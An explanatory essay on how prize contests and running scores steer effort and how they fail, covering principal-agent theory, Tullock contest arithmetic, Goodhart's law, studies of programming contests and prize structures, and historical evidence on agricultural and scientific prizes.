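# Prize contests and running scores as ways to steer effort, and how they fail

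## What prize contests and running scores are meant to do

In a prize contest, an organiser promises money or honour for the best work on a problem, or for the first work to reach a stated standard. A running score is a number that someone publishes and updates while the work goes on, so that people can react to it. Governments, charities, companies and online communities use both to steer people they do not employ or cannot supervise.

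Organisers use prize contests and running scores because they often cannot tell in advance who is best placed to reach a goal, and they cannot watch everyone who tries. The goal is the outcome the organiser values, whether or not anyone can measure it. The organiser picks something observable, publishes it, and attaches money, rank or attention to it. Any measurable quantity that stands in for the goal is a proxy, and a proxy that people can see or are paid for is a score.

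### From goal to outcome

Economists usually treat the problem as one of hidden effort. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the basic model. An agent (the person doing the work) chooses a level of effort *e*, at a cost to himself of *c(e)*. The principal (the organiser) sees only the result, *x = e + ε*, where *ε* is luck and measurement error, and she promises in advance to pay *s(x)* for it. She chooses the payment rule that leaves her the highest expected value of *x − s(x)*, subject to two constraints: the agent must prefer the intended effort to any other level, and he must expect to do at least as well as he would by staying out.

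The best payment rule resembles a statistical test. The payment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result if the agent worked hard, divided by its probability if he did not. The agent receives a bonus if the ratio is above one and a penalty if it is below one, and stronger evidence makes either larger. Holmström derives an "informativeness principle" from this, under which an extra measurement improves the contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. Ranking can therefore be useful when every contestant faces the same bad weather or the same unexpectedly hard problem. The rivals' results help show how much of any one result was luck, and comparing them removes some of the effect of that luck.

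In that model the result is what the principal wants. In many contests and most running scores it is only a proxy, which adds a step between the goal and the outcome. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

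| Link | In the school case | How the chain can break there |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Children learn what will serve them in life | The people in charge want different things, so no measure can fit them all. |
| Measure | A standardised test | The organiser counts what is easy to count instead of what matters. |
| Publication | The district prints each school's average | The figures come out too late, or in too muddled a form, for anyone to act on them. |
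| Reward | Teachers with high averages get a bonus | The payment is too small, too distant or too doubtful to change anyone's plans. |
| Effort | Teachers change how they spend their lessons | People work on the score and neglect the parts of the job that it leaves out. |
| Outcome | Pupils leave school better educated, or they don't | Luck and outside events swamp whatever the effort achieved. |

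Conflicts between goals are easy to overlook. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) points out that people want schools to produce satisfied adults, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens, and that these aims often conflict. A committee that chooses a test without addressing the conflict has a number but no agreed goal. Manheim thinks that using such a number is often worse than doing nothing.

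The reward can fail even when the measure is sound. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, recounts how the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem, but the Board of Longitude never awarded him the prize despite successful sea trials. Astronomers had come to dominate the Board and favoured a rival method based on astronomy. Innovators who expect such treatment will put in less effort from the start, which economists call the hold-up problem. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a guide for policymakers, argue that a funder who pays for results therefore needs exact terms. It is much easier to avoid paying for "work to improve pandemic preparedness" than for a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus.

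A reward changes the direction of effort as well as its amount. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. In some jobs the best contract is a flat wage, even though part of the work can be measured well. On this analysis, opponents of test-based pay for teachers had a coherent position.

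### The main forms

An inducement prize is a reward, announced in advance, for reaching a stated target or for doing best by a deadline. Windham divides these prizes into two kinds. In a goal-oriented contest, the first entrant to meet the target wins the money. Charles Lindbergh, for example, won $25,000 in 1927 for flying nonstop from New York to Paris, eight years after a New York businessman offered the prize. In a best-entry contest, judges pick the strongest submission, however far it falls short of what the sponsor wants. Clancy and colleagues call these absolute and relative prizes, respectively. The difference matters because a sponsor who can't define success can still run a best-entry contest.

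A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize or an office's employee-of-the-year award, is given afterwards for work that nobody aimed at a preset target. In practice, the two types of prize overlap. The United States Congress set up the Baldrige Awards in 1987 to recognise well-run companies, with no cash attached, and Windham reports that many firms improved their quality programmes in the hope of being considered.

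The other three forms are scores:

- A leaderboard is a public ranking of participants by their current scores, such as the list in a fitness app that orders a group of friends by the steps they have walked this week.
- Contribution points are a running total for each member of a community. Many question-and-answer websites add points to a user's account whenever other users vote for one of their answers.
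- A published risk estimate gives the current level or probability of some danger. The fire-danger board at the entrance to a forest is a familiar one. It ranks nobody and pays nobody, but it is there to change what campers do with their matches.

Inducement prizes are also a form of pull funding, which pays for research outputs and outcomes. Push funding pays for inputs, typically through a grant at the start. With pull funding, the funder generally does not spend the money until someone has achieved the goal, as the Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), a University of Chicago programme that promotes pull funding, explains. Another form of pull funding is the advance market commitment, in which a donor promises to top up the price of a product that does not yet exist, such as a vaccine.

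Pull funding moves the risk of failure from the funder to the people doing the work. This gives them a stronger incentive to succeed, and the funder doesn't have to guess which team or method will work, because teams that rate their own chances highly will choose to enter. The drawback is that teams must fund their own work until they win the prize. Clancy and colleagues note that firms and university laboratories borrow at higher rates than governments do, so the cost of waiting grows with each year of development, and a capable team without savings may never enter. If enough such teams stay out, a prize can lower the overall chance of success even though those who enter work harder.

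Organisers often combine prizes with funding for work in progress. Harrison lived for years on research grants from the same Board that withheld his prize. NASA's programme for private cargo flights to the International Space Station paid fixed sums at milestones, which allowed less wealthy companies, including SpaceX, to take part. Even Challenge Works, an organisation that has run more than 100 prizes, concedes that robust evidence of their effects is scarce.

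### Informing, selecting and motivating

People put a published number to three quite different uses. It can inform, by telling them how things stand. It can help someone select which people or projects get money, jobs or attention. Or it can motivate, by giving those who do the work a reason to change what they do. The University of Oxford's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management* describes a similar division by the political scientist Christopher Hood, who studied indicators in British public services as background intelligence, as rankings and as targets. He found that the side effects of one use do not necessarily carry over to the others. (A ranking can serve either to select or to motivate, so the two lists do not line up exactly.)

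Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?*, lists eight purposes a public manager might have for measuring performance and concludes that no single measure suits them all. To evaluate an agency, a manager needs to compare its outcomes with its spending and allow for outside influences such as the state of the economy. The figures for this may take years to collect. To motivate staff, the manager needs output figures in close to real time, and a target to compare them with. A running score that changes every day is likely to measure activity, because outcomes seldom change that fast.

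Selection also has problems. Behn asks what a city should do when its fire department misses its targets. Cutting the budget would punish failure, but if the department failed because it lacked equipment, the city should spend more. If the chief is incompetent, changing the budget won't fix the problem. The city can't tell from the score which explanation is right. Manheim adds that selecting on a number can mislead even when nobody changes their behaviour in response. A university that admits applicants on their grades will tend to admit some who got high grades by taking easy courses.

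Motivation is the most demanding use. Government Executive's *When Performance Measures are Counter-Productive* (2016) returns to the school test to explain why. Exam time is limited, so a test has to sample what pupils have learned. Suppose the syllabus has 100 topics and the test covers 20 of them. A class that has learned 60 topics, spread evenly, will on average get 12 of the 20 right, and its score of 60% accurately reflects what it knows. But if the teacher is paid by the score and can work out from old papers which 20 topics come up, she can drill those and skip the rest. The class then scores 100% while knowing only a fifth of the syllabus. Using a small sample to stand for the whole made the test accurate with little exam time, but it also made the test a poor target. Goodhart's law states the general point that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a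 target.

An organiser also cannot remove the incentive to shape a number simply by declaring that it is for information only. Before he became an economist, Holmström worked as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, where he gathered data for a computer model of the whole company. Nobody's pay depended on the figures, but the factory managers understood that head office would use the model to divide up investment, and they wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own plans would get enough money. Holmström came to distrust the data and recommended abandoning the project. Behn thinks almost any performance measure will end up being used to judge somebody, whatever its designers intended. If so, people have a reason to shape a published number as soon as they suspect that a decision depends on it.

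### Why existential risk is a hard case

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Someone who wants to reduce this risk faces an extreme form of the organiser's problem, because the goal is to keep something from happening, possibly for centuries.

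Holmström's likelihood ratio shows roughly how bad this is. Suppose that a research programme, if done well, halves the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, which would be a great achievement. A quiet year then has a probability of 99.9% if the researchers did the work and 99.8% if they did not. The ratio is about 1.001, so the correct bonus for a quiet year is almost zero. Even a hundred quiet years would only raise the ratio to about 1.11, and the bonus would come after the researchers had died. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence that they had shirked, but after an extinction there is nobody to impose the penalty. And nobody can rerun the century without the programme to see what difference it made.

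Paying for the outcome itself is therefore ruled out, so nearly every score in this field has to be a proxy: papers published, judges' marks for an essay, forecasters' probabilities, or an AI system's results on a safety test. Manheim warns more generally that when the final outcome falls outside the period anyone can measure, the relation between it and the intermediate results may be unknown. In the school case, a sceptic could follow the pupils for 20 years and check the outcome, but in this field that may never be possible.

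A coronavirus vaccine is a target that a laboratory could verify, so a funder could offer an ordinary inducement prize for it, though how far the vaccine lowers existential risk would remain a matter of judgement. Artificial intelligence is harder. Clancy and colleagues use it as their example of a problem that a policymaker can name but cannot write winning criteria for, because nobody can yet describe a provably safe system or the test that would confirm its safety. Under their scheme, a funder in that position who can identify capable researchers should turn to research contracts and actively managed programmes. For a funder who cannot, the only kind of prize available is a best-entry contest, which somebody wins even if no entry makes a catastrophe less likely.

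## How a prize changes the amount and direction of effort

A prize pays only one or a few entrants, though many have to do the work before anyone knows who will win. Each entrant has to guess how hard the others will try before deciding how hard to try. The standard model of this decision is simple enough to work through by hand and comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how lobbyists compete for political favours.

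### The basic contest model

Suppose *n* equally able people compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses how much to spend, in money or in time valued as money, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. An entrant who puts in $10,000 when everyone together puts in $100,000 has one chance in ten. Hinnosaar (2019), in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, gives the payoff for such a contest. If an entrant spends *x* and total spending is *X*, he expects to gain:

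*(x/X)V − x*

A further dollar raises his chance of winning, but by less each time, because it also makes the total larger. He stops when the last dollar buys exactly one dollar of expected winnings. If his rivals spend *Y* between them, that happens where *VY/(x + Y)² = 1*. Equal entrants all end up spending the same amount, so *Y = (n − 1)x*, and solving for *x* gives:

*x = V(n − 1)/n²*

For a prize of $100,000, this works out as follows.

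| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $1,960 | $98,000 | $40 |

Ten entrants settle on $9,000 each because none of them can gain by spending more or less. If the other nine spend $81,000 in total, an entrant who spends $9,000 has a 10% chance of the prize and an expected gain of $1,000. If he spends $10,000, his chance rises to about 11%, but his expected gain falls to $989. Spending $8,000 also lowers his expected gain to $989.

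As the number of entrants grows, each does less work, but the sponsor gets more work in total, up to a ceiling of *V*. The entrants' combined expected profit falls from $10,000 with ten entrants to $2,000 with fifty.

The figures rest on several assumptions. Entrants care about expected money and not about risk, and every unit of effort is equally burdensome. They know how many rivals they have, and they all choose their effort at the same time, without seeing what the others have done. (Showing them the standings changes their incentives.) A losing entry is worth nothing to its maker, and the winner gets nothing beyond the prize money.

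The last assumption often fails. In the model, total spending can never exceed the prize, yet teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, according to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*. They presumably also wanted the reputation and the later contracts, in which case *V* was far larger than the prize money. Such rewards can't fully explain overspending, because people also overspend when only the prize is at stake. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, review laboratory experiments on all-pay auctions, a closely related game in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. In most of them, the players together spent far more than the prize was worth. A sponsor can trust the direction of the model's predictions more than its dollar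 amounts.

Unequal ability can reduce effort. Suppose one of two entrants must spend $3 to do what the other can do for $1. By the same equations, each now spends $18,750 instead of $25,000, and the abler one wins three times out of four. The weaker entrant has less reason to try, so the stronger one can ease off. If two equally strong entrants are already competing, a third who needs $2 or more to match each of their dollars will not enter. Sponsors who want a lot of effort should therefore prefer an even match.

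### How many entrants to admit

A sponsor may care more about the best entry than about total effort. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) contrast a sales contest with a research contest. A sales manager wants to maximize total sales, whereas a research department will use only the best entry, so it wouldn't mind receiving a hundred bad ideas along with one outstanding one.

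In a contest with fifty entrants, each may do little work because the chance of winning is small, which is a problem for a sponsor who will use only one entry. Economic models by Taylor (1995) and by Fullerton and McAfee (1999) led to the advice to restrict entry, possibly to just two contestants. Two are enough for competition, and each has an even chance of winning, which makes serious work worthwhile.

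Terwiesch and Xu objected that this leaves out luck. Each additional entrant is another draw from the range of possible solutions, and the best of many draws tends to be better than the best of a few. In their model, the quality of an entry is the sum of the entrant's expertise, the return on effort, and a random term. When the random term is large, a bigger and more varied field can offset or even outweigh the loss of effort.

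The disagreement depends on how much spending affects an entrant's chance of producing something exceptional. Suppose that each of ten entrants spends $9,000 and has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If the sponsor admits fifty entrants, each spends $1,960. If success is pure luck and each entrant's chance stays at 2%, the sponsor's chance rises to 64%. But if each entrant's chance falls in proportion to spending, to about 0.44%, the sponsor's chance is only 20%, and she has fifty entries to judge instead of ten.

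Problems fall at different points between these extremes. Converting an engineering drawing from one file format to another takes expertise and care. Success in a logo design competition depends heavily on the sponsor's taste, which entrants can't know in advance. Terwiesch and Xu also describe problems that can be solved only by trial and error, where each experiment is equally likely to work.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the trade-off using 9,661 contests on 645 problems from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Groups of different sizes worked on the same problem at the same time. Adding competitors lowered scores across the whole distribution, consistent with the case for restricting entry, but the top score fell less than the rest. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge and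 had no standard method, the added chance of an exceptional entry outweighed the lost effort, so larger contests produced better winners. On more routine problems, the lost effort had the larger effect.

### Which entrants respond

In Terwiesch and Xu's theory, every entrant puts in less effort as the number of entrants grows. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a later correction, shows that some of the most expert entrants put in more. With more entrants, the best rival is likely to perform better, so an expert has to do more to win.

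An earlier model by the economists Moldovanu and Sela leads to a similar conclusion. In it, each contestant knows his own ability but not his rivals', and the best entry always wins. Adding a rival barely affects contestants with little ability, who had almost no chance anyway. Those in the middle mostly face others like themselves, so one more close competitor makes their effort less likely to win, and they cut back. The most able contestants, who could previously win without much strain, work harder to stay ahead.

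Boudreau and colleagues tested this in a 2015 study that comes close to an experiment. TopCoder's weekly contests gave each entrant 75 minutes to solve three programming problems. The company randomly assigned several hundred entrants to as few "rooms" as it could without putting more than 20 people in any room. Rooms held 15 to 20 people, and chance determined the size of each entrant's room. The data covered 755 rooms and 2,775 contestants between 2005 and 2007, with cash for the top two in each room. TopCoder also gave every regular contestant a skill rating based on past results.

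The researchers compared scores in rooms of 17 and 19 competitors. The extra rivals had no measurable effect on the least skilled, lowered the scores of those in the middle, and raised the scores of the most skilled. Only about 5% of the observations were at ratings where more competition raised scores.

Whether that helps depends on the sponsor's goal. Boudreau and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate an increase in room size from 14 to 25, with the prizes in each room unchanged. The average score fell by 41 points, compared with an average of 271 in the data, while the top score rose by 386. A sponsor who needs one excellent program would prefer the larger room, but a teacher who wants a whole class to practise would not. The simulation extends beyond the observed range of room sizes, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The tasks were also short, and the average cash winner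 received $110. A prize that requires three years of work may affect people differently, not least because most of the middle group could decide not to enter.

Performance also depends on who the rivals are. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) studied a much larger set of programming contests, with 16,846 coders and more than 4.6 million competitive encounters. Coders performed better on average when they were randomly assigned to compete against people with whom they had a history of rivalry. Again, the more skilled coders benefited, while the less skilled did worse against old rivals.

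### One large prize or several

A sponsor with a fixed purse has to decide how to divide it. The case for a single prize is clearest with two entrants. Suppose the sponsor splits $100,000 into a first prize of $60,000 and a second prize of $40,000. Both entrants are certain of at least $40,000, so they compete only for the $20,000 difference. By the Tullock formula, each spends $5,000, whereas each would spend $25,000 competing for a single prize of $100,000. In a larger field, the second prize is no longer guaranteed, but it still reduces what a leading contestant loses by slipping to second place.

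Moldovanu and Sela (2001) worked out when this argument holds for a sponsor who wants the most total effort. If each further unit of effort is no harder for a contestant than the one before, the whole purse should go to the winner. If effort gets steadily harder, several prizes may do better, because the best contestants already find it very hard to add another hour, and the money may produce more effort by encouraging those just below them. The right division depends on how quickly effort gets harder and how ability varies, which a sponsor will rarely know precisely. Risk is another reason to split the purse, since people who dislike gambling will discount a large prize they probably won't win.

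*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a field experiment run with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher in Baja California, Mexico. Contestants had 54 hours to develop software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to good medical equipment. The contest drew 184 people, about half of them in teams. After enrolment closed, the researchers randomly assigned each team or lone entrant to one of two schemes, each with $15,000 in prizes. One scheme gave the full amount to the best submission, and the other gave prizes to ten submissions, from $6,000 for the best to $600 each for those ranked fifth to tenth. Entrants competed only against others under the same scheme.

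People competing for the single prize were about as likely to submit a project as those under the ten-prize scheme (about 33% against 30%, a difference well within chance). Six industry experts judged the submissions and ranked the single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty (p = 0.042). Overall quality was also somewhat higher, but that difference could easily have been luck (p = 0.227), and the single-prize entries did no better on the other four criteria, such as ease of use. Participants under both schemes, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

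Graff Zivin and Lyons think that a large top prize encourages people to take risks on unproven ideas. This makes sense because an unusual idea that will probably fail but might come first is a better way to try for $15,000 than for $600. The evidence is thin, however. The quality comparisons rest on 42 submissions, and entrants with more taste for risk did no better under the single prize than cautious ones, though one might have expected them to if risk-taking were the explanation. The experiment gives a sponsor who wants novelty from a short contest a modest reason to prefer one big prize, but it doesn't show whether people would accept the same gamble for a project lasting years.

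A sponsor can also group contestants by skill. Boudreau and colleagues simulated splitting TopCoder's stronger entrants into separate skill divisions. In the simulation, scores rose among people near the top of each new division, who now had a real chance of winning, and fell among those near the bottom, who no longer had weaker competitors below them. Shifting prize money towards the upper division raised its best scores by more than the lower division's best scores fell. The fitted model also suggests that contestants valued finishing fifth or tenth, although neither place paid anything. For people who care about rank, each place is something like a prize, however the sponsor divides the money.

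### A target or a deadline

A prize can go to the first entrant to reach a target or to the best entry by a deadline, and the choice affects which improvements people make. With a target, work beyond it earns nothing. Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own, and the prize gave a team capable of 12% no reason to delay its entry until it got there. A team that doubts it can reach the target may not start, even if it could have made useful progress. With a deadline, any improvement raises the chance of winning, and the sponsor can set a minimum standard to avoid paying for a poor winner.

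A race to a target also rewards speed very heavily. If two teams are about to succeed, finishing a day earlier is worth the whole purse to them, but perhaps almost nothing to the sponsor. Challenge Works therefore recommends the first-past-the-post form to organisers who care most about speed. Best-by-deadline contests favour quality and novelty but are more complicated to judge. Terwiesch and Xu propose making the size of the award depend on how good the winning solution is. In their model, this gets more effort out of entrants than a fixed sum does, because the leading contestant still gains by improving an entry that would win anyway.

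Like the teachers paid by test scores, entrants under either form have reason to neglect qualities that the rules leave out. For inventions, Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018) propose letting the winner keep the patent as well as the prize. In a contest for the most efficient stove, the prize then rewards efficiency, and the prospect of sales gives entrants a reason to make the stove pleasant to use. This works only for things that people will buy, and it brings back the high prices that a prize in exchange for open access would have avoided.

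### Prizes, patents and contracts

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared prizes with patents and research contracts to determine when a government should use a prize. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly. Under a research contract, the government chooses the researchers and pays for their work. A prize buys the invention for the public, so anyone may use it. According to Challenge Works's summary, the best choice depends on what the government and the inventors each know.

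A patent requires the least from the government, because inventors usually have a better idea than officials do of the demand for a new product, and their earnings from the patent depend on what buyers will spend. The drawback is the monopoly price, which shuts out people who can't afford it but would have paid more than the product costs to make. Economists call the lost benefit deadweight loss.

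A prize avoids that loss, but someone has to set its size. If the government has good information about the invention's social value and the cost of the research, a prize is better than a patent. Without that information, it may offer too little and get nothing, or offer too much and waste money. A contract suits predictable work with a high chance of success. When research costs are uncertain, prizes and patents do better than contracts because they let the people who know most about the costs decide whether to attempt the project.

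Wright found that prizes work best when the problem is moderately difficult and few people are able to do the research. Having few capable researchers probably helps because even a large prize cannot then attract many entrants.

Some economists, including Spulber (2014) in *Prices versus Prizes*, reject the claim that replacing patents with government prizes would remove a large deadweight loss. Spulber also argues that prices in the market for inventions guide people towards what is worth inventing. A prize committee would not have that guidance.

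Others have tried to use market information to set the size of a prize. Kremer (1998) proposed that the government auction each new patent to the inventor's competitors, who can judge its value. The government would usually pay the inventor the auction value plus a markup and release the invention to the public. If the bidding reached $10 million and the markup doubled it, the inventor would get $20 million. In a few randomly chosen cases, the government would sell the patent to the highest bidder, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to bid honestly. Basing the reward on sales figures is simpler, but an inventor could inflate them by buying his own product.

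Wright's ranking is best treated as a set of questions for the funder. In *Procuring Knowledge*, Maurer and Scotchmer hold that one can compare such mechanisms only within a particular creative environment. A funder who knows what a vaccine is worth but not which laboratory could make it is in a different position from one who knows every capable laboratory but not what the result is worth.

### Duplicated work

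Prizes and patents both make people compete for the same reward, and rivals have good reason to hide their findings from each other. Wright treated this competition as a common-pool problem, like fishermen who each add another boat without considering how much it reduces everyone else's catch.

Suppose a discovery would be worth $1 million to the public, and any laboratory can spend $100,000 for an independent 30% chance of making it. The first laboratory adds $300,000 of expected value. A second adds $210,000, because it matters only if the first fails. A third adds $147,000, a fourth about $103,000, and a fifth about $72,000, which is less than it costs. The best number of laboratories is therefore four, so some duplication is worthwhile.

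A laboratory deciding whether to enter compares its own expected winnings with its own costs. If the full $1 million prize goes to one of the successful laboratories at random, a ninth entrant can still expect to win about $107,000 for its $100,000, so it enters. But it adds less than $20,000 to the expected value of the discovery, and most of its expected winnings would otherwise have gone to other laboratories. Nine laboratories spend $900,000 for a 96% chance of success, while four would have spent $400,000 for a 76% chance. After costs, the public gains about $60,000 instead of $360,000.

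A prize of $550,000 would attract exactly four laboratories. Challenge Works says that a well-informed funder should ideally set the prize at the discovery's full social value. That would be right for a lone inventor but is too much when several can enter, and Challenge Works does warn that an excessive prize leads to wasteful duplication. To arrive at $550,000, the funder needs to know the value of the discovery, the cost of an attempt and the chance that an attempt works. Under a contract, she could hire four laboratories directly, provided she knew which ones were capable.

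*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches the same general conclusion from a simple probability model. Uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competition can produce too much. If too many firms enter, they can do too much research in total while each does too little, which resembles the case of fifty entrants in the Tullock contest.

In the example, each laboratory's success was independent of the others', which made duplication more useful than it would otherwise be. If the laboratories all use the same method, they may all fail for the same reason. Letina and Schmutzler (2019), in *Inducing Variety*, point out that a variety of research approaches has an option value, because the sponsor can wait and see which turns out well.

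Entrants may not produce that variety on their own. Suppose that two teams are choosing between a method with a 40% chance of working and another with a 20% chance. If both choose the better method, they succeed or fail together, and each has a 20% chance of winning the prize. A team that switched to the other method would win outright if only its own method worked (12%) and half the time if both did (another 4%), for a total of 16%. So neither switches, and the sponsor has a 40% chance of getting a solution. With one team on each method, she would have a 52% chance. If the less promising method had a 30% chance of working instead of 20%, switching would raise a team's chance of winning to 24%, and the teams would choose different methods. A sponsor could offer a separate prize for the neglected method, but she would then have to know what the methods were, which a prize is supposed to make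 unnecessary.

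## What prizes have been shown to achieve

The contest models predict how hard people will work for a prize, but not whether that work gives the public an invention it would otherwise have lacked. Somebody would probably have flown nonstop from New York to Paris eventually, even without the $25,000 prize that Lindbergh won. To show that a prize caused an advance that wasn't already coming, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar people, machines or subjects for which nobody offered a prize.

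Few studies have tested whether prizes increase innovation. In 2007 the US National Research Council said that hardly anyone knew how innovation prizes work in practice or how effective they are. When the National Academies published *The Role of Inducement Prizes* in 2020, a committee was still gathering evidence on that question. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird reviewed the evidence for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (2022) and found only one article that set out to test whether inducement prizes cause more innovation.

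Challenge Works also found little robust evidence in its 2026 review, and says the existing studies cover such different kinds of prize that their findings are hard to generalise. It says the available evidence points to gains in intermediate outcomes, meaning steps on the way to an innovation. Because Challenge Works runs prizes itself, its claims about these gains are less credible than its account of how limited the evidence is.

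### A century of farm machinery

Only one article studies innovation itself, and it covers ploughs, reapers and steam engines. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions at its annual show. It published a list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring the force needed to pull each plough. The judges could also withhold a prize, as they did in 1877 with a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn, because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded the medal a year later to an improved machine.

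Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's contests against British patent records. They sorted the machines into twelve categories and checked whether a category drew more entries and more patents in years when the society offered more in prizes for it.

Prizes drew more entries. Doubling the total cash offered in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. The number of cash prizes seems to have mattered more than their size. Doubling the number while holding the average value fixed was associated with 23% more entrants, whereas raising the average value was associated with slightly fewer.

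Patents measure innovation more directly than contest entries do, and the results for patents are weaker. Over the whole century, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of either money or medals on patents from zero. This result is hard to interpret because the society chose which machines to favour. The prizes would look more effective than they were if it chose categories that were already advancing quickly, and less effective if it chose categories that were behind, as it did when it tried to help English reapers catch up with American ones.

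The years from 1856 to 1872 provide a cleaner test because the society decided in 1855 to rotate its prizes on a three-year cycle: machines for tillage and drainage, then for cultivating and harvesting, then for preparing crops and cattle feed. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same cycle by chance. In those years, offering one more medal in a category increased its patents by about 8%, or by 12 to 16% if the medal was gold. Doubling the cash increased them by less than 1%.

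Brunt and colleagues also separately counted the patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, which suggests that the owners thought the invention was worth something. A gold medal was associated with 23% more of these patents, although the estimate is less certain after accounting for cash offered in the same category. The society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years for which prize lists survive, so every gold-medal figure is based on few cases.

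Patents are also an imperfect count of inventions. Fewer than one in five entries had a patent, so most of the machines that the prizes may have encouraged don't appear in the results. But an inventor about to show a machine to his rivals has a new reason to patent it, which adds a patent without adding an invention. He might also hold back a finished machine until its category came up again.

The rise in patents could also have come from inventors moving from one kind of machine to another. In the working paper, the researchers followed people who entered or patented repeatedly, found no sign that prizes made them switch category, and concluded that switching could not explain the rise. The published article, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), says instead that redirected effort explains part of it. Challenge Works says that historical data show prizes creating new activity without reducing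 innovation elsewhere. If this claim is based on that study, it goes further than the published version does.

Inventors who never entered the competitions also took out more patents in the favoured categories. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the prize list which machines were worth working on. If so, part of the effect came from information rather than the reward, and a respected body might get some of that effect just by publishing a list of what it wants.

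### Scientists and their subjects

The best study of a modern inducement prize measures an outcome less directly tied to innovation. In 2005 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $2 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course. Sigurdson (2021), a doctoral dissertation summarised by Rethink Priorities, used a sample of more than 1,600 scientists and matched those who had taken part in the challenge with similar researchers who had not.

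Sigurdson used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among participants with the change among their matches. If participants went from four co-authors a year to seven while their matches went from four to five, the estimated effect of the challenge would be two additional co-authors a year, because the matches gained one without it. Sigurdson estimated that participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year over the following decade than their matches. They were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines.

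New collaborators may lead to new inventions, but gaining them doesn't show that anything was invented. Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups. A scientist who volunteers to race a robot across a desert may already have been keen to work with engineers from other fields, and his earlier publications might not show it.

There is far more data on recognition prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had no linked prize and had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the award, on six measures including papers, citations and new researchers.

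The honoured topics began to outgrow the topics they were matched with the year after the prize. Ten years on, they were producing 40% more papers than their matches and receiving 33% more citations. They had also attracted 37% more new researchers and kept 55% more of their existing ones. These figures are averages, and only 60% of the honoured topics outgrew their own matches.

Jin and colleagues rightly call these relationships "non-causal". A prize committee may see promise that ten years of publication counts don't show, such as an instrument that has just begun to work, and the topic would then have grown without the prize. Rethink Priorities described the same figures as "huge positive effects" and put a lot of weight on them, which seems too generous. The link between prize and topic is also loose, because there are about four topics for every award, and a committee that honours one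 discovery doesn't necessarily mean to honour every other topic on which the winner wrote ten papers.

Growth in one topic could also come at the expense of others. A little under half of the researchers new to the topic were publishing for the first time, while the rest had published before and took time from other work. This shift may please a funder who wants more people working on a neglected problem, but it doesn't mean that science as a whole produced more.

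Attention can shift within a topic too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints biomedical researchers to prestigious, well-funded positions. *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2018) found that after an appointment, other people's articles on closely related work were cited substantially less. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) found that the citation boost to the appointees' own earlier articles was small and short-lived. According to Rethink Priorities, the appointees' gain made up for the related articles' loss only in fields that scientists rarely cited.

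This seems to conflict with the growth that Jin and colleagues found, but both results can be true. Jin and colleagues counted everything published on a topic, including papers by newcomers, while Reschke and colleagues followed particular existing articles. Newcomers might cite the prizewinner and each other but pass over a rival who had done nearly the same work. A prize could then enlarge a field while making it harder for some people in it to get noticed.

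### What entrants spend

Advocates often say that a prize attracts several times its value in outside money. The usual example is the Ansari X Prize, whose 26 teams together spent more than ten times the $10 million purse. Rethink Priorities collected figures for other contests, which ranged from 2 to 50 times the reward. It guessed that the average large prize attracts 2 to 10 times its value.

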